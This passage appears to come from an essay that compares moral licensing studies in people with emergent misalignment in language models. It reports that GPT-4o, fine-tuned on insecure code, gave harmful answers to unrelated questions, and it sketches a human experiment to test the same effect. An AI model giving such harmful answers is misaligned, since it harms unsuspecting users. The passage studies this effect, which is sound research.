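Rotella and colleagues conclude that licensing is mostly about reputation. Once people have made a good impression on someone, they can behave a little worse without losing it. This would help explain why Donnelly and colleagues found so little licensing online, where participants usually answer alone. But the result for watched participants comes from only 546 people, and its corrected range is 0.00 to 0.79. The reputation explanation also fits poorly with Monin and Miller's third experiment, in which people with good credentials were more willing to express a politically incorrect opinion even to an audience that didn't know about those credentials.

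If reputation explains licensing, then licensing is weak evidence about whether an act changes a person's character. The person would have the same values as before and would be responding to what other people will think. When a misaligned language model gives harmful answers to unrelated questions from new users, it has made no earlier good impression on them that could excuse those answers.

### The missing human experiment

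One close match between people and language models is that the meaning given to an act can affect what follows. Training models on insecure code did not cause broad misalignment when users had requested the code for a class. Cornelissen and colleagues' participants behaved differently after recalling a wrong they had done, depending on how they thought about it. The evidence for models is much stronger, since the human result comes from an area where many findings have failed to replicate.

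However, GPT-4o was trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code, while most people in these experiments performed, recalled or imagined only one act. Small effects can add up when every example pushes the same way, as in the earlier calculation for one-sided data. A person who is unchanged by one dishonest act might still be changed by a job that requires a hundred of them, so these experiments can't show that bad habits spread less in people than in models.

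A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that trained people in one narrow kind of wrongdoing and then tested their conduct in unrelated situations. Such a study could pay people over several weeks to write product advice that hides safety problems, while their work and home life continued as usual. One control group would write honest advice. Another would write the same misleading advice, knowing that it would be used to teach customers to spot it. Researchers would later give everyone unrelated opportunities to lie, steal or help, in what appeared to be a different study.

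The researchers would need about 700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.15 standard deviations, the size of the licensing effect in Many Labs 3. They would also need to confirm that the misleading writers had become more willing to mislead customers unprompted, because the spread would be calculated as a fraction of that increase. An ethics committee might reasonably object, because the experiment would be most informative if it made some participants behave worse in the rest of their lives.
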